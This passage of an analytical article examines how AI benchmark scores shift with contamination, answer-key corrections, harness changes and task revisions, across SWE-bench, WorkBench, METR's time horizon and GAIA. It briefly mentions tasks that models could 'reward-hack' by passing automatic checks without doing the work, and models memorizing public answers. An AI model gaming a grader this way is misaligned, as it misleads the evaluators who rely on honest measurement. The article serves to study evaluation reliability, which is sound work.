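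Compare it with GPT-5.6 Terra. On the repaired Pro the two are nearly level, and Sonnet 5 is slightly ahead on both the full set and its hardest 51 tasks. On Verified, Terra is ahead by 15.8 points. Something that matters on Verified, and hardly matters once the tasks are fair, separates them. Memory of the answers is an obvious candidate, though Terra may just have had more practice with these 12 projects. The harness could also play a part, because both models used their developers' own harnesses on Pro and the minimal one on Verified, which may suit Sonnet 5 badly. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 ran in the minimal harness on both benchmarks and show a similar split: 94.9% and 95.6% on the repaired Pro, but 80.0% and 95.4% on Verified. (GLM 5.3 is much stronger on the hardest Pro tasks, so in that pair skill probably accounts for part of the gap.)

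None of this shows how many points contamination added to Opus 5's score, but the ceiling calculation gives a worst case. Suppose Opus 5 solved all 82 flawed tasks through inside knowledge and GPT-5 solved none of them. Opus 5 then solved 403 of the 418 sound tasks (96.4%) and GPT-5 solved 345 (82.5%), a lead of 58 tasks. If GPT-5 solved some of the flawed tasks, it solved fewer of the sound ones and the lead is larger. So at least 58 of the 140 extra tasks that Opus 5 solved, about two fifths of the gain, came from tasks in which OpenAI's audit had found no fault.

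The worst case doesn't account for models remembering the answers to sound tasks. Tasks that were never public help check for that. DeepSWE consists of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. On it, Anthropic reports 68.8% for Opus 5 and 59.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, a gain of 9.8 points. The same two models are 8.4 points apart on Vals AI's run of Verified. The scales differ, and scores on Verified are much closer to the maximum, but the newer model is clearly better at programming tasks whose answers it had no chance to learn. This comparison covers only the last step up to 97.0%, not the whole gain since GPT-5.

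## WorkBench: correcting the grading and re-running GPT-4

WorkBench tests whether AI agents, which are models that use tools through a harness, can do office work. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, March 2024) reported that the best agent tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, June 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%.

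By then they had also corrected the answer key, reworded some tasks, made one tool less strict and replaced the harness. The gain of almost 55 points therefore reflects both a better model and a different test. But they also ran GPT-4 on both the old and the corrected tasks, so most of the calculation separating these two effects can use measured scores.

### How the simulated office works

The agent works in an invented company with five databases: a calendar of 300 events, 500 emails, 500 records of website visits, 200 customers and 300 project tasks. It has 26 tools for searching and changing them. The 690 tasks come from 69 templates, ten from each. Some need a single action, such as canceling the next meeting with Nadia. Others need up to 12 actions and may depend on a condition. For example, the agent may have to book a meeting with Sam if page views fell by more than 10% in the past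 week, and send an email otherwise.

The grading software compares the final state of the databases with the state they should be in, and any difference means failure. The steps the agent took don't affect the grade, so an agent that tries to use a board called "Front End", gets an error and corrects the name to "Front end" still passes. This method is cheap to run and needs no human or AI judge, but it only works if the expected state is right and the agent has a fair chance of reaching it.

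An agent can also pass 122 of the original tasks by doing nothing, for instance when there is no meeting to cancel. An agent that never acted would score 17.7%, so even a low score can overstate what an agent can do. Mixtral-8x7B scored 16% in 2024, but only 2% on tasks that required an action.

### Three of the corrections

The simulated date is Thursday, November 30, 2023. Some tasks depend on what happened in the "last 7 days", such as a request to schedule a catch-up with Akira unless the user and Akira have met in that time. The original key subtracted seven from the date and so started on November 23, which includes eight days. If the last meeting was on the 23rd, the correct answer in the key was to do nothing, and an agent that counted seven days and booked the catch-up was marked wrong. The corrected key starts on the 24th.

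This changed only a few tasks, and the old answer key was arguably right. The 2024 instructions set the clock to midnight at the start of November 30, so the previous seven 24-hour periods reach back to the start of November 23.

The chart problem was much bigger, affecting 56 tasks. A typical task is to make a line plot of the most popular source of website traffic since November 27. The data ends on November 29, and the answer key used that as the chart's end date. An agent that plotted up to the current day produced the same chart, but the charting tool puts the end date in the filename, so the filenames didn't match and the grader failed the agent. The grader now accepts either date.

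In 2024, Styles and colleagues attributed errors of this kind to the model. GPT-4 made an unintended change in 54% of the website analytics tasks, and they explained that it often plotted the wrong time period. Some of those periods were probably wrong only because they included an extra day with no data.

That also affects a safety result in the 2026 paper, which reports that harmful side effects fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 to 1.9% for Fable 5. The 26% comes from the old version, and the paper gives no corrected figure. If GPT-4 had failed all 56 chart tasks because of the filename, that would explain about 8 points of the 24-point drop. Most of the drop would remain, and it looks real, since GPT-4-turbo, a close relative of GPT-4, still causes side effects in 22.3% of tasks on the corrected version.

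The third correction was to the search tool for project tasks, which returned at most five results. Some requests required the agent to assign work to whoever had the fewest or the most tasks. With 300 tasks in the database and no tool that lists the employees, the agent couldn't count each person's tasks. The tool's 2024 description also omitted the limit, unlike those of the calendar and customer searches. Styles and Miller raised this tool's limit to 200. They kept the limit of five on other searches, where an agent can get the remaining results by searching again with narrower terms.

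They also fixed tasks in which the instructions read "more than" but the answer key was based on "less than", so an agent that followed the instructions failed. They rewrote the tool descriptions to list the allowed values and limits, which could help an agent on any task, including those that had no errors.

### From free text to native tool calls

The 2024 harness used a format called ReAct. The model wrote a thought, then the keyword "Action", then a short block of structured text with the name of a tool and its inputs. The harness searched the model's text for this pattern and ran the tool. GPT-4's most frequent error was leaving out the keyword. When it did, the harness didn't run the tool, even if GPT-4 had correctly worked out which meeting to cancel.

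Styles and Miller switched to native tool calling for the 2026 comparison and ran all 24 models this way. The harness sends a list of tools through the model provider's interface, and the model returns its choice in a fixed structure, with a separate field for each input. Many providers can also restrict the model's output as it writes, so that it cannot produce a malformed call. The harness no longer has to find a call in prose, and the formatting failures disappeared.

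GPT-3.5's results show how much an old protocol can lower a model's score. In 2024 it scored 0% when given all 26 tools, because their descriptions did not fit in its context window. In 2026, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 31.3%. The later run must have used a version with a larger context window, so this is not a true re-run of the same model, but the 0% was clearly caused by the length of the prompt rather than by the model's ability to do office work.

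### Splitting the 55 points

The decomposition needs one score besides the two in the headline, which is GPT-4's score under the new protocol. The closest available number is 57%, its score on the corrected tasks:

97.7 − 43 = (97.7 − 57) + (57 − 43)

54.7 = 40.7 + 14

The 14 points have two parts, because there is also a score of 49% for GPT-4 on the old tasks.

| Model | Tasks and grading | How the harness got tool calls | Score | Change |
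|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | Free text, one try | 43% | – |
| GPT-4 | Original | Free text, with retries | 49% | +6 |
| GPT-4 | Corrected | With the same retries | 57% | +8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | Native tool calling | 97.7% | +40.7 |

The 2026 paper doesn't explain the first 6 points. It mentions only that GPT-4 was "resampled the same way on both" versions, and leaves the reader to wonder why 49% differs from the 43% in its own headline. The answer is in the 2024 paper. When GPT-4 left out the keyword, the harness repeated the task up to five times, with a setting that made the model's output more varied, and accuracy rose from 43% to 49%. So these 6 points are a protocol effect too. They come from a harness that forgives a formatting mistake. (The 2024 paper also has a different 49%, for GPT-4 with only the tools that each task needed, but "resampled" points to the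 retries.)

The corrections produced the next 8 points, or about 55 tasks. Styles and Miller describe this gain as "the benchmark getting fairer, not the model getting smarter". They count 56 tasks whose wording or answer changed, or 90 to 95 including other fixes that let correct attempts pass. If GPT-4 had failed 95 such tasks before and then solved 57% of them, its average rate on the corrected version, it would have gained 54 tasks, close to the measured gain of about 55.

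The fit may be partly luck. The paper doesn't make clear whether its count includes all 56 chart tasks, and the better tool descriptions may have helped on other tasks. The GPT-4 scores are also whole percentages with no error bars, so rounding alone could turn an effect of 7 or 9 points into 8.

On the corrected tasks, the best score rose from 57% to 97.7%, a factor of 1.7. This gain of about 41 points is three quarters of the headline gain. The paper's statement that completion on the corrected benchmark "roughly doubled" compares a corrected score with an uncorrected one. The improvement is much larger when measured by failures. GPT-4 failed 43% of the corrected tasks and Fable 5 failed 2.3%, about one nineteenth as many.

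Some of the 41-point difference still comes from the change of harness. Styles and Miller don't name the harness used for GPT-4's 57%, but retries only make sense with the old free-text format. Retries rescue some badly formatted attempts, while native tool calling prevents nearly all of them. Any further gain GPT-4 would have made with native calls is therefore counted as part of Fable 5's lead. The size of that gain is unknown because GPT-4 is not among the 24 models run in the new harness.

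### Was GPT-4 the right starting point?

GPT-4-turbo did run in the new harness and scored 61.3%. If it had been available in March 2024, its score would be a better baseline than GPT-4's 57%, and the remaining gain would shrink to 36.4 points.

The full release of GPT-4 Turbo missed the date by a few days. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-4 Turbo* shows that the name "gpt-4-turbo" refers to a version dated April 9, 2024, and The Decoder's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4 model for ChatGPT and via API* (2024) reported its release that day. However, OpenAI had offered paying developers a preview since November 2023 and a second one since January, so someone building an office agent in March 2024 could have used either. The 2026 comparison doesn't list separate scores for the previews, so 61.3% is only a guess at how they would have scored. The 2024 paper doesn't specify its version of GPT-4,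 so it may have used a preview.

The starting date matters more than the choice between these two models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and scores 69.0% on the corrected version. A trend line that started two months later would show a rise of only 28.7 points.

### The run that is missing

Styles and Miller did not run Fable 5 or any other new model on the old version, so nobody can calculate the split in the other order, and the interaction between model and protocol is unmeasured.

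As a rough estimate, if the 95 affected tasks had rejected every correct attempt before the corrections, Fable 5 would lose about 13 points on the old version and score around 84%. GPT-4 loses only 8 points because it would have failed many of those tasks anyway. On this estimate, the corrections would account for 13 points of the headline gain instead of 8. The change of harness would probably account for less of the gain if measured on Fable 5 instead of GPT-4. Newer models have had far more training in using tools, so a return to free text would likely lower Fable 5's score less than it lowered GPT-4's.

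Image recognition offers some support for the idea that corrections help strong models most. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images selected because models get them wrong. Selecting images this way also tends to pick out those with wrong labels. When the grading accepted corrected labels as well as the original ones, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images for which no accepted answer was correct. A strong model makes fewer real mistakes, so bad labels can cause a larger share of its errors.

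The other gap is contamination, because WorkBench's tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and it has no private set. Styles and Miller therefore call the trend "an upper bound on real progress". As with SWE-bench, exposure alone doesn't guarantee a good score. GPT-5.1 is much newer than GPT-4-turbo but scores slightly lower, at 60.0%. The "upper bound" doesn't account for saturation, though. After the corrections, GPT-4's successors could gain at most 43 points, and Fable 5 gained nearly all of them, so even a much better model could hardly have scored higher.

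Corrected answers can help detect memorization, because a model that has memorized the old key should lose points wherever the key changed. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tried this on a benchmark in which models choose the meaning of a word in context. On the 211 items with a new label, GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost 5, so it was evidently not repeating the old labels. The same test would work on the WorkBench tasks whose answers changed, but Styles and Miller don't report separate scores for them.

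### Corrections on other benchmarks

An eight-point change is fairly typical for this kind of correction. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. It approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and set aside 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

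Such gains warrant a little suspicion. Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to help find the faulty questions, although human experts made the final decisions. A search that concentrates on questions where models disagree with the answer key will mostly find errors that lowered the models' scores, and can easily miss errors that raised them. The WorkBench corrections have a similar slant, as nearly all the published examples are of good attempts that were marked as failures.

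Correcting the database queries in an answer key has raised some scores and lowered others. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 agents that turn ordinary questions into queries, using original and corrected versions of part of the BIRD benchmark. Twelve agents improved, and the relative changes ranged from −7% to +31%. On average, an agent gained 16.4 examples that had been marked wrong under the old key and lost 8.0 that had been marked right, so removing undeserved passes offset about half of the gain.

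*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a much larger correction, which lowered scores on τ-bench, a benchmark that also grades agents by the final state of a database. To find the correct final state, τ-bench's grading function resets the database, runs a reference solution on it, and leaves the result in place. This does not affect scores from the benchmark's own harness, which records the agent's database beforehand. Chen's harness, however, graded each attempt again after the session had ended, when the database held the reference solution's result instead of the agent's. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the success rate over 4,320 attempts fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first.

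## METR's time horizon: a new set of tasks and a steeper trend

SWE-bench and WorkBench report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, whereas the evaluation group METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's chart shows these horizons growing exponentially since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that The New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

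In January 2026 METR changed the tasks behind the chart, and the estimated rate of progress since 2023 rose by about a quarter. METR also published old and new estimates for some of the same models, so readers can see where the increase came from.

### From human working time to a doubling time

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that this is the case for 29% of tasks.

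These times are probably longer than someone who already knows the job would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new results, describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

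p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, p is the model's probability of success, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same formula is easier to use when written as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are even. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1. Its odds are 4 to 1 on a 30-minute task, an 80% chance of success, and 1 to 4 on an eight-hour task, a 20% chance. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which for this model is 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes.

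On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

Finally, METR plots each horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. For example, a rise from 10 to 80 minutes over 600 days is three doublings, so the doubling time is 200 days.

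Adding long, hard tasks to a benchmark lowers every model's percentage score, which is a mix effect. An advantage of this method is that the same change need not lower the horizon, because the curve already accounts for models doing badly on long tasks. If the curve has the right shape, the horizon changes only when the new tasks are harder or easier for a model than their length suggests.

### What METR changed

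METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks driving the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, while AI capabilities were advancing rapidly. In response, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*, its announcement of the new version. It removed 15 tasks, added 73, and changed 53 of the 155 it kept. Of those 53, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both, so 26 tasks changed length. Only 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite, were unchanged.

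METR changed or removed tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty, or they were easy to "reward-hack", meaning to pass the automatic check without doing the intended work. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its in-house testing software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

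| Models in the trend | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the change in the post-2023 trend as "20% more rapid" progress, but 20% is the reduction in the doubling time. The estimated speed rose by 26%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8, so horizons seemed to grow 6.9-fold each year instead of 4.6-fold.

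The two confidence intervals overlap, but this is only weak evidence that the difference is noise. The intervals show how much the result could vary with a completely new set of tasks, and as METR points out, the two versions share many tasks. Chance should therefore produce a smaller difference than the intervals suggest.

### Mostly a change in GPT-4

The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell while those for recent models rose. The table gives the horizons in minutes for eight models with estimates under both versions. The last column expresses each change in doublings because the trend is measured that way.

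| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5 | −46% | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.1 |

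On a logarithmic scale, a change of a few minutes can matter a lot. The time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by about five minutes and GPT-5's rose by 76, but GPT-4's change is twice as large when measured in doublings.

A straight line fitted to these eight models by release date gives a doubling time of 166 days under version 1.0 and 131 days under version 1.1, almost exactly METR's own figures. Since the same eight models reproduce the difference in doubling time, it evidently didn't come from the slightly different sets of models METR used for its two trends.

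In the same calculation, about three quarters of the change in slope comes from lower estimates for the three GPT-4 models, and the rest from higher estimates for the five later ones. A line through the five later models, all released in 2025, has a doubling time of 122 days under the old version and 118 under the new one. Five models released over nine months are too few for a precise trend, but the revision seems to have mainly widened the apparent gap between GPT-4 and the later models, with little effect on how fast the later models seem to improve.

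GPT-4's horizon is in the range where the time a task takes humans is least related to its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found that the difficulty of a typical task in this suite barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

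Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's type of curve did. They also substantially changed the estimates for six models whose horizons METR had put between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases on the chart.

So we can't conclude that GPT-4 can only handle tasks half as long as METR had thought, though it probably did do worse on the new tasks. METR's curve has no flat stretch and draws on a model's results at every length, and Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons correlate almost perfectly with their own ability scores. The chart seems to measure ability well, but in a somewhat misleading unit. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either.

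METR hasn't said which of its changes to the tasks lowered GPT-4's time horizon and raised GPT-5's. Repairing faulty tasks may explain part of GPT-5's rise, since repairs probably help strong models most, as in the rough estimate for WorkBench. Repairs don't explain GPT-4's fall, which suggests that the added tasks were hard for their length or that GPT-4 had been passing some of the old ones too easily.

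### Was it the new software?

The change of software could have caused some of this, so METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those models on the new tasks with both. Those three have an estimate for every combination of tasks and software, which is a fuller comparison than any of the other benchmarks so far has provided. The figures are again in minutes.

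| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes, which looks right overall. On the old tasks, three models did worse with Inspect and two did better, with an average drop of about 6%. On the new tasks, the differences were very small. When METR compared success rates task by task on the old suite, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria.

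The o3 results again show that the order of subtraction matters. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% with Vivaria, from 94 to 116 minutes, and by 53% with Inspect, from 78 to 119 minutes. Some of that gap is surely random variation between runs, which also limits how precisely anyone can split the total.

GPT-4o is a partial exception to METR's conclusion. Changing only the software cut its horizon from about nine minutes to six, and so did changing only the tasks. This matters because GPT-4o is the model in the comparison closest to the older GPT-4s, whose falling horizons did most to steepen the trend. But the software didn't cause the March 2023 GPT-4's 35% drop, because METR had tested that model on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it. That drop must come from the tasks and chance. The November version's horizon fell by 57%, and the software may have contributed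 to that drop.

### Relabeling a task from four hours to eight

The revision also contains a true case of stage migration. METR changed the human completion time it assigned to 26 tasks, and for 13 of them it changed only that time. Those 13 tasks moved to different length groups with the same work and the same check, just as scans moved the lung cancer patients to a later stage.

Suppose a model attempts five tasks. Three are labeled as four hours long, and it solves them 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. The other two are labeled as eight hours long, and it solves them 30% and 10% of the time. Suppose METR then gets better data on the length of the 40% task and relabels it as eight hours.

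| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 60% (80, 60, 40) | 70% (80, 60) |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 20% (30, 10) | 26.7% (40, 30, 10) |
| Success on all five tasks | 44% | 44% |
| Time horizon from METR's formula | 4.7 hours | 5.5 hours |

Average success rises in both groups although the model did nothing differently. With only two task lengths, the fitted curve passes exactly through the two averages. Before the change, the odds of success are 3 to 2 at four hours and 1 to 4 at eight hours, and the curve reaches even odds at 4.7 hours. After the change, the odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 11, and the curve reaches even odds at 5.5 hours, a gain of 17%.

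Average success across the five tasks stays at 44%, just as overall survival stays the same when patients change stage. Unlike that average, the time horizon depends on the tasks' lengths, so relabeling can change it.

This kind of relabeling could also change the trend. A weak model that fails all five tasks gets its horizon from much shorter tasks, so relabeling would barely affect it. Assigning longer times to long tasks would therefore mainly raise strong models' horizons and make the trend steeper, while shorter times would make it flatter.

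METR did not report how much the 26 new times contributed, or whether they were mostly longer or shorter than the old ones. For a rough comparison, a test METR published in March 2026 counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and those of older models by less. That test changed the times of all the longest tasks, so new times for 26 tasks probably explain only a small part of GPT-5's 55% rise, unless METR's old estimates were very far off. METR has released the data for both versions, so anyone could refit the new results using the old times for the 13 tasks where only the time changed.

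The new times may well be more accurate, but METR has few measurements for long tasks. It timed people on six of the 14 long tasks in version 1.0 and on five of the 31 in version 1.1. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The increase from 14 to 31 might include a few old tasks that became "long" when METR revised their times.

### Models that METR could not run again

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them in version 1.0. Some of the rest had been so far behind the best models of their time that they wouldn't have affected the trend. Others were no longer available to outside users. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness because they came out before models routinely used tools.

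Hospitals can keep old scans and restage patients years later, but once a company withdraws a model, evaluators usually can't re-run it, so its scores stay on the old scale. METR only just avoided this with the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview, which it tested on the new tasks before they were withdrawn.

The missing re-runs make the unchanged doubling time of 196 days since 2019 less reassuring. METR calculated it by joining old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new estimates for all later models, so the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is measured across two versions of the test. That jump shrank because the new estimate for GPT-4 is lower. Slower growth before 2023 now offsets faster growth afterward, and METR notes that a straight line fits slightly less well than before.

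If the three early models had also lost half their horizons on the new tasks, the long trend would contain about one more doubling than the twelve or thirteen it has now, and its doubling time would be closer to 180 days than to 196. Their horizons might have changed much less, because the weakest models can only do the shortest tasks, and METR added none of those. Checking this would now require rebuilding the harness for those models.

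### The fitting error and the shape of the curve

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its estimates under both versions. The fitting procedure penalized steep curves, a common technique called regularization, and this made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its horizon, so the data mainly determine the left part of the curve. From there, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made the estimated horizon too long. For weak models, the estimates tended to be too short.

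The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the error had made the trend look slightly too steep. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and version 1.1 shows about six and a half doublings between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Removing the error would therefore lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, much less than the difference between 131 and 165 days.

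In its analysis of the mistake, METR also tried other reasonable choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon at about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

This happens because the logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very short task. Models sometimes fail easy tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, as one would expect from a better record. Curves that handle such failures differently lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR got the best predictions on held-out tasks by giving all models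 the same slope, which is also the starting point for Nguyen and Fithian's work.

Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest labels, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. One attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

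The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Measured in doublings, that is a bigger change than the January revision made for any of the 2025 models in the table. Almost all of the drop came from removing a few tasks about optimizing machine learning code, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the public tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

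All of this affects the horizons much more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with several treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

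An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. To change the slope, an error has to affect weak and strong models differently, as January's new tasks did. ErnestScribbler describes one possible bias of this sort that can't be confirmed or ruled out from METR's public data. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the chart would understate recent progress.

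### A better test or faster progress?

METR thinks the new suite is "overall an improvement", even though it says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the trend describes a slightly different quantity. On this view, the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days reflects the change in the test and is not new evidence about the models.

The improvement is clearest at the top of the range. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon under version 1.0 and 2.3 times under version 1.1. The newer estimate is still very uncertain, but the older test barely constrained how good the model might be.

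METR's old tasks already supported the conclusion that AI progress had accelerated, with time horizons growing about tenfold a year. Version 1.0 gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, which works out to a factor of 10.2 a year. METR's updated figures support a similar rate, but some commentators outside METR treated the January update mainly as news that AI was speeding up.

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and about 210 historically. All three figures came from the old tasks, and the post described progress as somewhat faster than the historical rate.

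The choice of starting year affects the trend more than the change of tasks does. On the old tasks, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time from 165 days to 109. Switching to the new tasks and keeping the 2023 start shortens it only to 131. So the acceleration looks real, and the new suite made it look somewhat larger, mostly by lowering the estimated time horizons of the earliest models in the trend. A forecaster who read the drop from 165 to 131 days as a speed-up since last year would be wrong, because that drop comes from the change of tasks.

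### Beyond 16 hours

Version 1.1 didn't stay ahead of the models for long. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By February, Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, though Cotra declined to take the number literally.

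The raw results behind that estimate are easier to interpret. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. A model that can do most of the longest tasks clearly has a long horizon, but the test can't measure how long because no task takes more than 30 hours.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Slopes that depend on models near that limit should be read with the same caution, since small changes in the tasks or the curve shift those models' estimates the most.

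Cotra points out that a month-long software project usually breaks into smaller pieces that several people can do in parallel. If a model can do each piece and keep track of the whole, its success on the project is little evidence that it can do a single piece of work that truly takes a month. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a whole team would need instead.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The rest of the title describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

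*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the latest estimates, which put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between January's doubling times of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. Because the tasks differ and the new trend includes newer models, these comparisons don't show whether AI progress sped up or slowed down during 2026. Showing that would require a trend for the same models on both suites, like the one that traced most of January's change to GPT-4.

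## Same model, different harness and token budget

METR's change of software had a fairly small effect on its estimates overall, but a different harness can change a score far more. GPT-4's lowest score on SWE-bench Lite was 2.7%, with an early harness that searched the project for relevant-looking files and gave them to the model. Its highest was 28.3%, with CodeR, which divides the job among several agents with different roles.

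The 25.6 points between those scores are a protocol effect. A chart of the best score on Lite could have risen tenfold without a single new model, so OpenAI recommended testing models repeatedly, even after training ends. (Whether better software around a model should count as AI progress is a separate question.)

The gaps for newer models are smaller, but still large enough to distort a trend. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* puts the effect of switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified at up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface used to connect to the model can also matter. The developer Minimax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that many harnesses use.

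### Three harnesses on GAIA

Scores from different teams are hard to compare because the teams may also have used different prompts, budgets or tasks. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried to change only the harness. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

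The baseline harness was a simple loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and using a tool. The second had the model play three roles: a planner, an actor who carried out each step, and a rater who reviewed the work. The third had the model write a complete plan without tools, then start over with that plan provided.

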